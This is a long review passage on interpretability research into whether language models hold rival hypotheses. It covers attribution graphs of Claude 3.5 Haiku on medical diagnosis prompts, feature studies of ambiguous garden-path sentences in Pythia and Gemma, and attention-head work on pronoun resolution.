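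This was the decisive measurement in the calculation about features P and B. If the preeclampsia features had been inhibiting the biliary features, suppressing them should have made the biliary features more active. Biliary activity stayed flat, which fits the simpler account that each group of features supports its own questions and the candidates affect each other only when the model converts logits into probabilities. The biliary features may have been promoting a question about appetite from the start, and that question became the most probable once "visual disturbances" lost the support of the preeclampsia features.

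The rhyme experiment produced a similar result. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the "habit" features stayed at 98% of their original level rather than becoming more active. In this version of the test, they then let the model write the whole second line afresh, 500 times per condition. Lines ending in "rabbit" fell from 22% to 2%, and lines ending in "habit" also fell, from 34% to 26%. Lines ending in "it" rose from 34% to 44%, and the rest of the lost share went to other endings.

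### Three more patients

The second patient is a 35-year-old woman whose severe headache began that morning at the gym. The pain is at the back of her head and feels different from her usual headaches, and ibuprofen hasn't helped. She is also nauseous and a little dizzy. The model generates a question about neck stiffness, with the explanation that it could be a sign of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a stroke in which blood leaks into the space around the brain. In the graph, headache features activate features for sudden "thunderclap" headaches and for subarachnoid haemorrhage, which promote the word "neck". Features for the symptoms of meningitis are also active, although Lindsey and colleagues don't consider meningitis particularly likely in this case.

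The haemorrhage features provide part of the input to the meningitis features and raise their activation. If the model treated the two diseases as rivals, we would expect a negative link, like the one between competing hypotheses in Thagard's ECHO. The positive link more likely reflects an association, since both diseases cause headache and a stiff neck and medical texts often discuss them together. Alternatively, the meningitis features might represent the stiff neck itself, as a typical symptom of meningitis, in which case they are a step towards the answer rather than a second diagnosis.

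The third patient, aged 24, recently lived in a college dormitory. She has a sudden severe headache, confusion, a fever of 102.5°F (about 39°C), a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model outputs a question about a rash, which accompanies some forms of meningitis. Features for neck stiffness activate features for meningitis, which promote "rash". The model writes that the question would help to tell meningitis from other possible causes. The researchers describe no features for any other cause, although pruning may have removed some.

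The last case is the least clear. A 45-year-old man has felt tired and slightly short of breath for a month, and his ankles swell by the end of the day. These are typical signs of heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly. The model asks about chest pain. Features for heart failure are active and receive input from the features for swollen ankles and shortness of breath. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle, as in a heart attack, are also active. Both groups promote the word "chest", partly through features for chest pain.

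Lindsey and colleagues could not find a good explanation for why the coronary features were active. These features receive only weak input from the features for the man's symptoms. Their main input might pass through error nodes or attention patterns, which the graph doesn't explain. Alternatively, they might become active whenever a prompt describes a middle-aged man with a heart complaint. In either case, the graph does not show that the model inferred this diagnosis from the evidence.

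Asking about chest pain is an excellent way to distinguish the two conditions, because sudden, severe chest pain is more typical of acute coronary syndrome than of heart failure. The researchers could not tell whether the model chose the question for that reason, or whether the immediate threat to life from acute coronary syndrome played a part.

To choose a question by how well it distinguishes two diseases, a model has to compare how likely the symptom is under each. Suppose the diseases are equally probable, and a symptom occurs in 80% of patients with the first and 10% of patients with the second. A "yes" raises the probability of the first disease from 50% to 89%, and a "no" lowers it to 18%. If another symptom occurs in 90% of patients with either disease, asking about it leaves both at 50%. But if each disease feature in a model promotes that disease's symptoms, and these contributions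 add up, the model would tend to choose the useless question because both diseases' features promote it.

The contributions in the heart case do add up in this way. Chest pain is a good symptom to ask about, but the model could have chosen it without comparing the diagnoses. Neck stiffness fits the same pattern. It is common in both haemorrhage and meningitis, so it does little to distinguish them, though it would help distinguish both from a migraine. Researchers could test this with cases where the symptom most typical of both candidates differs from the one that best distinguishes them. If the model reliably chose the distinguishing symptom, simple addition would not be enough to explain its choice.

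### How the cases do on the five tests

The evidence is strongest for co-activation. Features for two diagnoses, or at least for the symptoms of two, were active on three of the four prompts. In the preeclampsia case, the researchers describe the biliary features as active simultaneously with the others, though their written account doesn't specify the token positions. They also don't compare the strength of the two groups. The figure's percentages measure each group against its own starting level, so they don't show whether the biliary hypothesis was nearly as strong as preeclampsia or barely active. The biliary features might also only reflect the topic, since articles about abdominal pain in pregnancy probably mention gallbladder disease too.

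The preeclampsia features do fairly well on the evidence test, since their strongest inputs are the two findings that matter most clinically. For the biliary features, the researchers say only that the patient's findings together activate features for potential diagnoses, not which findings contribute to the biliary ones. The acute coronary features do badly, since hardly any of their visible input comes from the man's symptoms.

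Nobody has reported how the diagnosis features respond when the clinical findings change. Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test on the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital were largely unaffected. The medical equivalent would be to suppress the pregnancy features, or to rewrite the prompt with normal blood pressure. The preeclampsia features should then weaken considerably and the biliary features hardly at all.

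Suppressing the preeclampsia features changed the answer, which is a clear result for the influence test. But the intervention was so strong that a feature that normally adds 1 to the logit of "visual" would instead subtract 2, which might overturn an answer that other paths also supported. Setting the features to zero would be a fairer test of how much the model relies on them.

The researchers report no experiment that suppressed the biliary features, so the test of those features is incomplete. The new question about appetite is weak evidence of their influence, because loss of appetite accompanies many illnesses and goes naturally with the nausea mentioned in the prompt. Yellowing skin or pain after fatty meals would have been a more specific sign of biliary trouble. The model's explanation names biliary disease, but the model wrote it after the answer and may have fitted it to the word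 "appetite". Lindsey and colleagues warn that written reasoning often misrepresents what a model has computed.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" did suppress both candidates together in its rhyme experiment, and "habit" disappeared from the list of most common endings. Suppressing preeclampsia and the biliary disorders together would show whether the question about appetite depends on the biliary features. If that question remained the most likely answer, the switch to it when only preeclampsia was suppressed would be little evidence of a second diagnosis.

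The evidence is mostly against rivalry. If the woman does not have preeclampsia, biliary disease becomes more probable, because something else must explain her pain and liver results. But the biliary features did not become more active. The positive link from haemorrhage to meningitis is also evidence against rivalry, provided those features represent the two diseases.

The 98% is better evidence that the model itself lacks a strong direct link from preeclampsia to the biliary features if those features come after the layer up to which the researchers held activations fixed. If they come before it, their steady activation only confirms that the graph has no such link. Late suppression is also still possible, since it would leave the biliary features' activation unchanged. No one has reported measuring the biliary features after adding a line to the prompt that confirms or rules out preeclampsia.

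The graph traces how preeclampsia leads to the model's top answer, but it doesn't locate a point where the model settles on preeclampsia over biliary disease. There may be no such point, because the prompt asks for a question, and a model can choose a question without deciding on a diagnosis. It only has to select which symptom to name, and ordinary competition between logits is enough for that. The test for settlement would be easier to apply with prompts that ask directly for the most likely diagnosis.

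### A textbook case and the search for replications

Lindsey and colleagues describe the preeclampsia case as simple, with "textbook" symptoms and a clear-cut candidate diagnosis, and offer it as a proof of concept. Real differential diagnosis usually involves much more ambiguous patients. An easy case is a poor test of whether the model holds rival hypotheses, because the model can answer correctly by considering only the leading diagnosis. If the alternatives affect its answers at all, they should matter most when the findings support different diagnoses.

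The researchers also selected cases where their method had worked. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call the published examples a biased sample. The preeclampsia graph therefore shows that this model can use an intermediate diagnosis to reach an answer, but not how often it does so. For some of the prompts that yielded no insight, the model may not have used an intermediate diagnosis, and for others it may have used one that the transcoder didn't capture.

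The analysis also depended heavily on judgement. The cross-layer transcoder had 30 million features, and the researchers grouped the relevant ones into supernodes by hand. They call the resulting diagrams "subjectively determined simplifications". The full graph for the pregnant woman contains many features for other medical concepts, some with no obvious bearing on her case, and someone else might have found a third candidate disease among them. But the researchers chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

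The researchers also note that the graphs leave out some of what the model does. They write that part of its reasoning often follows logical steps, but that it seems to use many heuristics in parallel, some more clinically sound than others. They say the case is not a reason to trust a model's medical answers without a human expert. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku as a lightweight model in October 2024. Current models are far more capable and may handle the same prompts quite differently.

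Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, so an independent check would have to use an open model. Several groups have rebuilt the method for this purpose. A joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues with researchers from four other organizations, including Google DeepMind, describes a public library that builds attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, a small Llama model and Qwen3-4B. Users had created more than 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia by the time of the review. The replications reproduced many of the original findings. For example, Gemma-2-2B activates features for Texas as an intermediate step from Dallas to Austin, alongside a direct shortcut.

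None of the replications in the review is clinical, and no later clinical replication seems to have appeared. One likely reason is that the models are small. The review notes that small models often have less interesting behaviours and mechanisms than Haiku. A model with 2 billion parameters may also be too poor at diagnosis for its successes and mistakes to be informative. The review also reports that error nodes are so common in many graphs that researchers cannot trace the important parts.

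According to the same review, transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in a model's activations into separate features. For example, other researchers have found that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs of the same task show separate features for particular combinations of digits. Something similar could happen in diagnosis if a model stored its probabilities for preeclampsia, biliary disease and everything else as a single point in a triangle, as the small transformers did with hidden states. A transcoder might split that point into separate disease features, and researchers would then see two distinct candidates where the model had one graded representation.

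Some of the dependence on judgement may be avoidable. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features in Gemma-2-2B with a script instead of by hand. It tests the groups with a swap, suppressing one group, amplifying another and comparing the result with a matched random control. The worked example is again Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had done such a swap by hand in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

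Researchers could improve on the preeclampsia experiment by replacing the preeclampsia features with gallbladder features taken from a prompt about an obvious case of gallstones. If the model then asked about something specific to gallbladder disease, that would show that these features can determine the question, which the switch to "decreased appetite" doesn't establish. A random change of equal size would show whether any disturbance that large pushes the model toward a vague question. The researchers report no such control for the medical case.

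### Understanding, or the appearance of abduction

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, take an optimistic view of the preeclampsia graph. They ask whether a doctor could have reason to trust such an answer, and they think this depends on how the model reached it. The model could go directly from the words of the prompt to "visual disturbances", which would require no grasp of what is wrong with the patient. Or it could go from the findings to a disease and then to the disease's other symptoms, following the connections that a doctor relies on. They conclude from the graph and the inhibition experiment that Claude took this indirect route. They add that the model brings rival hypotheses "into play, much as a differential diagnosis would".

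Their definition of understanding is fairly modest. A model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from what they call sound circuitry. Sound circuitry is a set of features and connections that match the structure of the subject closely enough to produce correct answers reliably, for a certain kind of task and range of cases. In the given case, this circuitry must also be active, be applied correctly and control the output. The definition doesn't require consciousness, or a single place in the model where the understanding resides.

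They use "polyphonic" to describe the many mechanisms that work in parallel inside a model, some more reliable than others. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for their successors, until the last group has to deliver one verdict. They also point out that "the" preeclampsia feature is shorthand for several features with slightly different contents. A sound method may include crude parts. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path estimates a sum of around 92 and another works out that the last digit is 5, and Claude needs both to get 95. The unexplained coronary features in the heart case could likewise belong to a sound method, but someone would have to show that the other parts make up for these features' weakness.

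Queloz and Beckmann caution that inspecting how the model produced a single answer can justify only local trust, for this type of diagnosis in this type of case, because the connections are specific to preeclampsia. They contrast these connections with a circuit in the open model Llama-3.1-8B that performs addition whether the problem concerns plain numbers, months or hours. Finding a similarly general procedure for differential diagnosis, one that works for any pair of diseases, would justify much broader trust, but nobody has found one.

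Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, they argue that language models have a stochastic core and only appear to perform abduction. They distinguish weak abduction (coming up with a plausible hypothesis) from strong abduction (inferring the best of several). Models seem to do the first, and even the second when a prompt lists the options, but Floridi and colleagues attribute this to training on huge amounts of writing in which people explain things.

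Floridi and colleagues give the example of a man called Bob, unconscious on a kitchen floor beside a spilt cup of coffee. A good model would suggest, as a detective might, that he slipped on the coffee and hit his head, or that he fainted and dropped the cup. It might add that slipping seems more plausible. They argue that the model is copying a familiar pattern, including ending with the most likely cause, and doesn't check its candidates against reality. It also tends to offer an explanation when a careful person would ask for more information, which they call over-abduction.

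They expect models to do well when the best explanation is obvious and to struggle when a patient has a rare disease or an unusual combination of symptoms. The best explanation is obvious in the preeclampsia case, so both accounts predict the model's correct answer. They argue from how models behave and how training works, not from measurements of activations, and their examples of failure come from models from 2025 or earlier.

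The graph does count against part of the sceptical account. Floridi and colleagues write that a model that sees the word "smoke" often outputs "fire" because the two words frequently appear together as effect and cause. But "preeclampsia" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, and the answer still changed when the researchers suppressed the features for it. The answer therefore depended on an intermediate step, which is missing from an account that links the words of the prompt directly to the words of the answer.

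The step could still be an association. Training may have taught the model to connect high blood pressure in pregnancy with preeclampsia, and preeclampsia with visual disturbances, and two learned associations in a row don't obviously amount to an inference. Queloz and Beckmann could accept this description and reply that associations count as understanding once they mirror how the disease and its symptoms are related. The two sides would then disagree about which processes count as understanding, and another graph of the same kind would not settle that.

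The stochastic core doesn't rule out abduction either. A transformer computes its token probabilities by a fixed calculation, which is what the attribution graph concerns. Chance normally enters only when the model picks a token from those probabilities. Floridi and colleagues also accept that a Bayesian network, which is thoroughly statistical, effectively performs inference to the best explanation when it computes the most probable cause of a patient's symptoms. So a statistical process can perform abduction if it works with hypotheses, but they maintain that a language model works with sequences of tokens instead. The preeclampsia features are some evidence against this, since they represent a possible condition of the patient and influence what comes next.

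The sceptics have a stronger case on strong abduction. Harman's inference to the best explanation requires a comparison between hypotheses, and none of the four graphs shows one. Suppressing the preeclampsia features did not change the activity of the biliary features, and in the heart case the features for both diagnoses promoted the same word. The phrase "rival hypotheses" in Queloz and Beckmann is therefore stronger than the experiment supports. The graph shows features for two possible diagnoses active together, and the features for one of those diagnoses have a demonstrated effect on the answer.

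The two accounts also differ over checking a hypothesis against reality. Like the model, a doctor who has only just read the woman's notes hasn't verified anything, and she would begin by asking a good question like the one the model proposed. Researchers could test whether the model can use the reply by continuing the conversation and telling it that the woman's vision is normal and her urine contains no protein. Those findings would make preeclampsia less likely but wouldn't rule it out. If the preeclampsia features then weakened and the biliary features gained influence over the next question, the model would be revising its candidates in response to evidence, and it would be much harder to attribute its first answer to a familiar pattern of words.

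## Two readings of an ambiguous sentence in Pythia and Gemma

Ambiguous sentences allow a more controlled experiment than the four medical cases, which each involved a different patient and different diseases. Researchers can write dozens of sentences with the same structure, run them through small open models, and choose ones whose two readings can't both be right. A patient can have preeclampsia and gallstones at once, but a noun that begins a new clause can't also be the object of the verb before it.

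A reading of an ambiguous sentence is a guess about its structure, while a diagnosis is a guess about a cause, but both raise the question of whether a model holds several candidates at once. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, tested this more directly than earlier work had, by looking for features of two rival readings that were active together.

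### Serial and parallel readers

The fragment "After the politician signed the bill" can continue in two ways. If the politician signed the bill, a comma should come next, followed by the main clause. If he signed something unnamed, "the bill" begins the main clause and "was" can come next. "The guitarist knew the song" is ambiguous in much the same way. The sentence can end there or continue with "was too long", which makes "the song" the subject of a new clause.

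In both fragments, the last noun could be either an object or a subject. Most people expect an object and slow down when they reach "was", which shows that the noun is a subject. Linguists call these garden-path sentences, after the expression "to lead someone down the garden path", meaning to mislead them.

Psycholinguists have argued for decades about whether people keep the second reading in mind. On a serial account, a reader builds one structure at a time and has to go back when it fails. On a parallel account, she carries several structures along, some more probable than others. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, point out that a system trained to predict the next word has good reason to be parallel, because the best prediction averages over all the readings:

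P(next word) = sum over readings of P(next word | reading) × P(reading)

Suppose the object reading of the politician sentence is 80% likely, and "was" has a 0.1% chance of coming next under that reading and a 10% chance under the subject reading. The correct probability for "was" is then about 2%. A model that had dropped the subject reading would assign it 0.1%, and training would penalize the model heavily whenever "was" did appear. But a model could also learn the 2% figure from similar texts without representing either reading.

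A language model's mild surprise at a garden-path sentence is poor evidence that it had kept the right reading in reserve. On one difficult type of sentence, the small model GPT-2's surprise predicts a slowdown of about 8 milliseconds in human readers, who slow down by more than 300. One possible explanation is that the model had the right reading available all along. Timkey and colleagues tested this idea with models that predict words from explicit parse trees, which let them set the number of trees a model kept, from 1 to 1,000. Keeping only a few trees made the garden-path effect larger, but it remained far below the human one, even when they allowed the models only trees with the wrong reading.

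Surprise at a word also depends on both the particular word and the structure of the sentence. After "The dog chased the", "table" is much more surprising than "cat", but the sentence has the same structure with either word. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, measured only how far each new word shifts the probabilities of different structures. This measure fitted human reading times on garden-path sentences better than surprise did. But they calculated the probabilities with a parser trained for the purpose, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary language model represents. Researchers have to look at the model's activations to find that out.

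### Finding features for each reading

Hanna and Mueller started with 72 garden-path sentences, 24 for each of three structures, adapted from an existing set. They made two unambiguous versions of each sentence by changing the verb. "Rejected" needs an object, so "After the politician rejected the bill" has only the object reading. "Arrived" can't take an object, so it allows only the subject reading. Their main model was Pythia-70M, a six-layer model that is very small by current standards, and they repeated much of the work on Gemma-2-2B.

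The probabilities a model gives to the next token show which reading it prefers. A comma (in the politician sentences) or a full stop (in the guitarist sentences) indicates the object reading, and its probability is called p(GP), for garden path. The word "was" indicates the subject reading, and its probability is called p(non-GP). Pythia preferred the object reading of the politician sentences and the subject reading of the guitarist sentences. People also recover more easily from misreading the guitarist type.

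In sentences with the third structure, such as "The woman brought the mail", the woman may have brought the mail, or another person may have brought it to her. Hanna and Mueller excluded this structure from the later analyses because Pythia gave little probability to either test token. That left 48 sentences.

Next they looked for SAE features that influenced the difference p(GP) − p(non-GP). Switching off tens of thousands of features one at a time would take too long, so they estimated each feature's effect as

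estimated effect = a × (slope of the difference with respect to a)

where a is the feature's activation. The slope can change on the way from a down to zero, so they averaged it over a series of intermediate values. A feature with an activation of 0.4 and an average slope of 0.5 would have an estimated effect of 0.2, enough to pass their threshold of 0.1. In Pythia, 65 features passed for the politician sentences and 155 for the guitarist sentences. The researchers call each set, together with the links between its features, a circuit.

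The researchers labeled all of these features by hand because they had found that language models were poor at labeling grammatical features and tended to describe words or meanings instead. Most of the features were simple word detectors in the lowest layers, such as one active only on "the". Some features in the upper layers distinguish the two readings. One is active mainly on objects and on nouns after prepositions, and another on the subjects of embedded clauses. A third is active wherever a subordinate clause could end. In the politician sentence, that is at "bill" under the object reading and at "signed" under the subject reading. The researchers set aside features that had no clear meaning.

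### What the averages imply for a single sentence

Hanna and Mueller count a model as considering both readings if an ambiguous sentence activates features for both, such as subject and object features on the last noun. They ran Pythia on the ambiguous sentences and recorded the activations of interpretable features in its upper three layers. The mean activations for the two readings ranged from 0.27 to 0.41 across the two sentence types, and more than half of the features for each reading were active. They conclude that the model explicitly represents both readings.

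These are averages over many sentences, and they leave a lot open about any one of them. Take the simplest case, with one feature for each reading and 24 sentences. If each feature is active on 13 sentences, just over half, the two must overlap on at least 2, because 13 + 13 is 26. On the other 22 sentences, the model might have activated only one reading. In general, if p and q are the average shares of features active for the two readings, then the share of sentences on which both readings have an active feature is at least

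p + q − 1

That comes to 10% of sentences if both shares are 55%, and 50% if both are 75%. At the other extreme, a model could produce a similar average by activating half of each group on every sentence, in which case both groups would always be active together.

The real overlap is probably well above the minimum, because each reading has several features and only one needs to be active. If each reading had five features that were active independently on half the sentences, both readings would have at least one active feature on about 94% of sentences. But features for the same reading probably tend to be active on the same sentences, which would lower the figure. The published averages are not broken down by position. Either a count of the sentences on which both groups were active or separate figures for the last noun would answer the question.

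The way the researchers selected the features also makes the activity look more impressive than it is. The estimated effect is a multiple of the activation, so a feature that was inactive on every test sentence would score zero and never enter the circuit. Hanna and Mueller argue that any activity is meaningful because SAE features are inactive on almost all inputs. That is true of a feature picked at random, but they picked these partly for being active on the test sentences. The selection didn't guarantee grammatical features for both readings, so finding them is more informative.

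Hanna and Mueller report the features' activations only for the ambiguous sentences. The unambiguous versions, which already existed, would have made a good control. Replacing "signed" with "arrived" should make the object features much weaker. If it doesn't, those features may be active on any noun in that position. This is the evidence test described earlier.

Hanna and Mueller did run this control on a second kind of evidence, from parse probes. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues developed these probes in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* to read grammatical structure from a model's activations on an incomplete sentence. Hanna and Mueller trained similar probes on Pythia, which take the activations for two words and give a probability to each possible relation between them. For the verb and the last noun, the probes mostly favoured the object reading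 in the politician sentences and the subject reading in the guitarist sentences. But they gave both readings moderate probability at every layer except the last, where the probes work badly.

The second reading's probability could never be exactly zero, because the probes compute it from exponentials, which are always positive. On the unambiguous sentences, the probes usually ranked the correct relation first, but in most cases they still gave some probability to a reading that the verb ruled out. Some of the apparent ambiguity therefore comes from the probes. The probes are also not fully independent of the feature analysis. In the layers with the clearest grammatical features, 35% to 45% of the circuit's features were also among the most important for the probe.

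### Reversing the preferred reading

The strongest results come from the interventions. In the politician sentences, Hanna and Mueller set the subject features to 2.0 on the last noun and the object features to zero. They also switched the clause-end features on at the verb and off at the noun. This changed Pythia's preference from the comma to "was". The opposite changes to the guitarist sentences made it prefer the full stop. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect in either case.

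The features came from only 24 sentences per structure, so they might have been peculiar to those sentences. To check, the researchers repeated the interventions on a benchmark with almost 8,000 sentences of each type, and the preference reversed again. (The original sentences were a small subset of it.)

The features for the two readings clearly influence the next word. The interventions were strong, however, as an activation of 2.0 is five to seven times the mean in the ambiguous sentences. They also raised one reading and removed the other in the same run, so they don't show whether one reading suppresses the other. Testing that would require switching off only the object features. The circuits contain links between features, but Hanna and Mueller did not test what those links do. They mention that some could be "NOT" relations, in which one feature suppresses another, which is the kind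 of inhibition that nobody found in the medical cases.

The result for Gemma is weaker than the word "reversed" suggests. On the guitarist sentences, the intervention raised the probability of the full stop from 0.0005% to 0.4% and cut the probability of "was" to a ten-millionth of a percent. This made the full stop more likely than "was", but the two tokens together had less than half a percent of the probability, so it is hard to say that the model had moved to the object reading. Hanna and Mueller acknowledge that other continuations had probably become more likely than either token.

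### How much of the mechanism is missing

A circuit is supposed to account for a model's behaviour on a task, and researchers measure how well it does so with a score called faithfulness. Let m be the logit of one continuation minus the logit of the other. They calculate m three times for each sentence: with the whole model, with only the circuit's features active, and with all features set to zero. Faithfulness is the average over sentences of

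[m(circuit) − m(all zero)] / [m(whole model) − m(all zero)]

A circuit scores 1 if it reproduces the model's preference exactly. Pythia's circuit for the guitarist sentences scored 0.20, so it recovers about a fifth of the preference. Its circuit for the politician sentences scored 3.48, so the circuit's preference is more than three times as strong as the model's. Gemma's circuits, with 179 and 182 features, scored 0.07 and 0.23. The researchers also helped every circuit by letting it use all the features in the lowest layers, even those that hadn't passed the threshold.

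A score of 3.48 is no better than a low one. Hanna and Mueller think it is probably this high because the circuit lacks many of the features that promote the object reading. When they lowered the threshold to admit more features, the score moved unevenly toward 1, but getting close took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand.

Some features for each reading are active, and finding the missing features wouldn't change that. But without the missing features, we can't compare the strength of the two readings. Their averages are similar, from 0.27 to 0.41, but the readings could still differ considerably in strength if the features absent from the politician circuit mostly belong to one of them. The circuits are also too incomplete to show where a model settles on a reading.

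### Follow-up questions and recognizing an ambiguity

People often keep the wrong reading of a sentence after the rest of the sentence has ruled it out. When asked about "The boy fed the chicken smiled", many say that the boy fed the chicken, although the sentence means that someone fed the chicken to the boy. Hanna and Mueller used questions like this to test what a model does with its earlier features once it has seen the whole sentence. It might reuse them and correct its first analysis, which they call repair, or build a new analysis of the grammar, which they call reanalysis.

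Pythia was no use for this experiment because it mostly gave the same answer to every question. Gemma correctly answered 83.3% of the questions about guitarist-type sentences and 70.9% of those about politician-type sentences, where guessing would give 50%. But the features behind its answers were almost entirely different from the ones that had predicted the next word. The two sets shared no features for the guitarist type and overlapped by 0.2% for the politician type. Manipulating the features that had predicted the next word also barely changed Gemma's accuracy.

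Some of this gap is expected because the circuits explain different choices, one between punctuation and "was" and the other between "Yes" and "No", and both are incomplete. The interventions are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion. The features that most influenced the answers had little to do with grammar. Many, such as those active on "Certainly" or "Of course", simply promoted one answer. Hanna and Mueller found no sign of repair or of a new grammatical analysis in Gemma.

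A doctor who keeps two diseases in mind can use both for whatever comes next, whether a question, a test or a conversation with the family. By contrast, Gemma's features for the two readings affected the next word but had hardly any influence when the model was asked about the same ambiguity.

Larger models also have trouble with these questions. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested 31 models. GPT-5 at low reasoning effort got 46.8% right on garden-path sentences, against 93.7% on other sentences that people find hard. People scored 25.8% and 32.4% respectively. The garden-path questions all target the tempting misreading, so the scores aren't comparable with Gemma's. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5's accuracy by 29 to 55 percentage points, depending on the type of sentence, but reasoning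 lowered accuracy in many smaller models. The yes/no format probably doesn't explain the errors, because *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025), by the same researchers, had found similar mistakes when models had to paraphrase a sentence or draw it. Garden-path prompts also lead the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to write slightly longer chains of reasoning on average, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025).

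Hanna and Mueller distinguish representing an ambiguity from recognizing it. A model can have subject and object features active on one noun without any mechanism detecting that only one can be right, just as a hospital chart can contain two incompatible diagnoses without anyone having noticed the conflict. Recognition would require a further mechanism that responds to the conflict or decides between the readings. People need recognition to get a pun, and doctors need it to see that they should order another test. Hanna and Mueller claim only that models represent both readings, and leave recognition to future work.

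In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) found that a handful of neurons, sometimes just one, indicate whether a question is ambiguous, starting in the early layers. By manipulating these neurons, they could make a model decline to answer a question it would otherwise have answered directly. The neurons mark a question as ambiguous without identifying its possible meanings, which is close to the reverse of what Hanna and Mueller found. An experiment could connect the two findings by switching off the features for one reading and checking whether the ambiguity signal weakens.

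### Abandoned readings in larger models

Nobody seems to have repeated the feature analysis on a larger model. The closest follow-up, *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026), uses other methods to study whether a reading that a sentence has ruled out still affects the text that follows. It covers 24 open models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters.

A typical test sentence is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", in which "the deer" looks like an object until the reader reaches "ran". After a sentence like this, Ding measured how strongly a model preferred "While the nurse washed the baby" to "While the nurse washed, the baby", to see whether it treated "the baby" as an object. He used comparison sentences with a comma after the verb, or with a verb like "slept" that can't take an object, to subtract the effects of punctuation and of the particular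 verb. The remaining effect averaged 0.72 in log-odds, which about doubles the odds of an object. That is 76% of the effect of a sentence in which the deer really is the object.

In some of the strongest models, part of this effect comes from the word sequence rather than the grammar. Ding also tested "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", which contains the same string, "hunted the deer", but doesn't allow the deer to be an object. This version typically produced about 12% of the original effect across all models, but 45% in Llama-3.1-70B.

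The abandoned reading survives because a transformer computes its vectors for "the deer" before it reaches "ran", and no later word can change them. Ding replaced these vectors with those from a version with a comma before "the deer", which makes the deer a subject from the start. Across nine models, this left 37% of the effect, and in the two largest, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, it left about 1%. When Ding instead replaced the vectors for "ran into the woods", the effect stayed intact on average. Those later vectors separately influence the model toward the correct structure.

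So both readings are present in the context after the sentence ends, but at different positions. Co-activation requires them at the same position, and Ding's experiments weren't designed to test for that. A strictly serial reader that recorded each reading in turn and erased neither would produce the same pattern. The result shows that large models retain a rejected candidate and that it continues to affect their output, but not whether they compared it with the alternative before "ran".

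Ding also looked in seven models for a single direction that separates objects from subjects. In only three of them, shifting the noun's representation along that direction weakened the effect more than shifting it in random directions. The abandoned reading therefore appears to be spread over several directions, and a feature labeled "object" may capture only part of it. This fits the low faithfulness of most of Hanna and Mueller's circuits. Ding also found that the sentences with the largest lasting effect on later text were not the ones whose comprehension questions models most often got wrong. This supports Hanna and Mueller's finding that answering questions about a sentence and predicting its continuation depend on different parts of a model.

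The persistence extends beyond grammar. Ding gave nine models pairs of statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of them, the odds of predicting the first day were still 2 to 10 times as high as in a context that mentioned the same day for a different event. A diagnosis might persist in the same way after a later line in a patient's notes rules it out, although Ding tested only short statements built from templates.

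## Possible referents and answer options

In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" refers to Paul. If the last word is "available" instead, "he" refers to George. Computer scientists call such pairs Winograd sentences. Resolving the pronoun takes knowledge of the world, in this case of how a phone call can fail. Winograd sentences are closer to diagnosis than garden-path sentences are, because the candidates are people in a described situation rather than ways of parsing a sentence.

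Nobody seems to have studied ambiguous pronouns with sparse features (SAEs, transcoders or attribution graphs). The existing work is on attention heads. In the best-understood case of a model choosing between two people, the sentence isn't really ambiguous.

### Pronouns and attention heads

An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the larger the attention weight its position gets, and the more that position's value (the information it passes on) contributes to the head's output. The weights add up to 1.

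In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) used 200 Winograd pairs to trace how the last word determines which name the pronoun refers to in ALBERT, a model that fills in blanks. They replaced the pronoun with a blank and compared the probabilities of the two names. The largest ALBERT preferred the right name in both sentences of a pair 31.5% of the time, compared with 94.1% for people.

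They then swapped activations between the two sentences of a pair to see where the difference between "successful" and "available" mattered. In the early layers, it mattered only at that word. In the middle layers, some heads moved the information to neutral places such as the comma, and others moved it to the two names. In the last layer, one head decided the answer by attending from the blank to one of the names.

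This experiment shows how the model connects a clue to the right name, but not whether it had represented both people as candidates beforehand. ALBERT reads the whole sentence at once, so it always has the clue. The models behind chatbots read from left to right, and at "he" they have not yet reached "successful". Both people are still possible referents at that position, so it is the natural place to look for features of each.

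In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) studied a different choice in left-to-right models, mainly Qwen3-1.7B. A model can continue "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" with "them" or "her". Two heads in layer 23 attended to both women when the model predicted "them". When the researchers replaced "sister" with "bike", these heads attended mainly to Mary.

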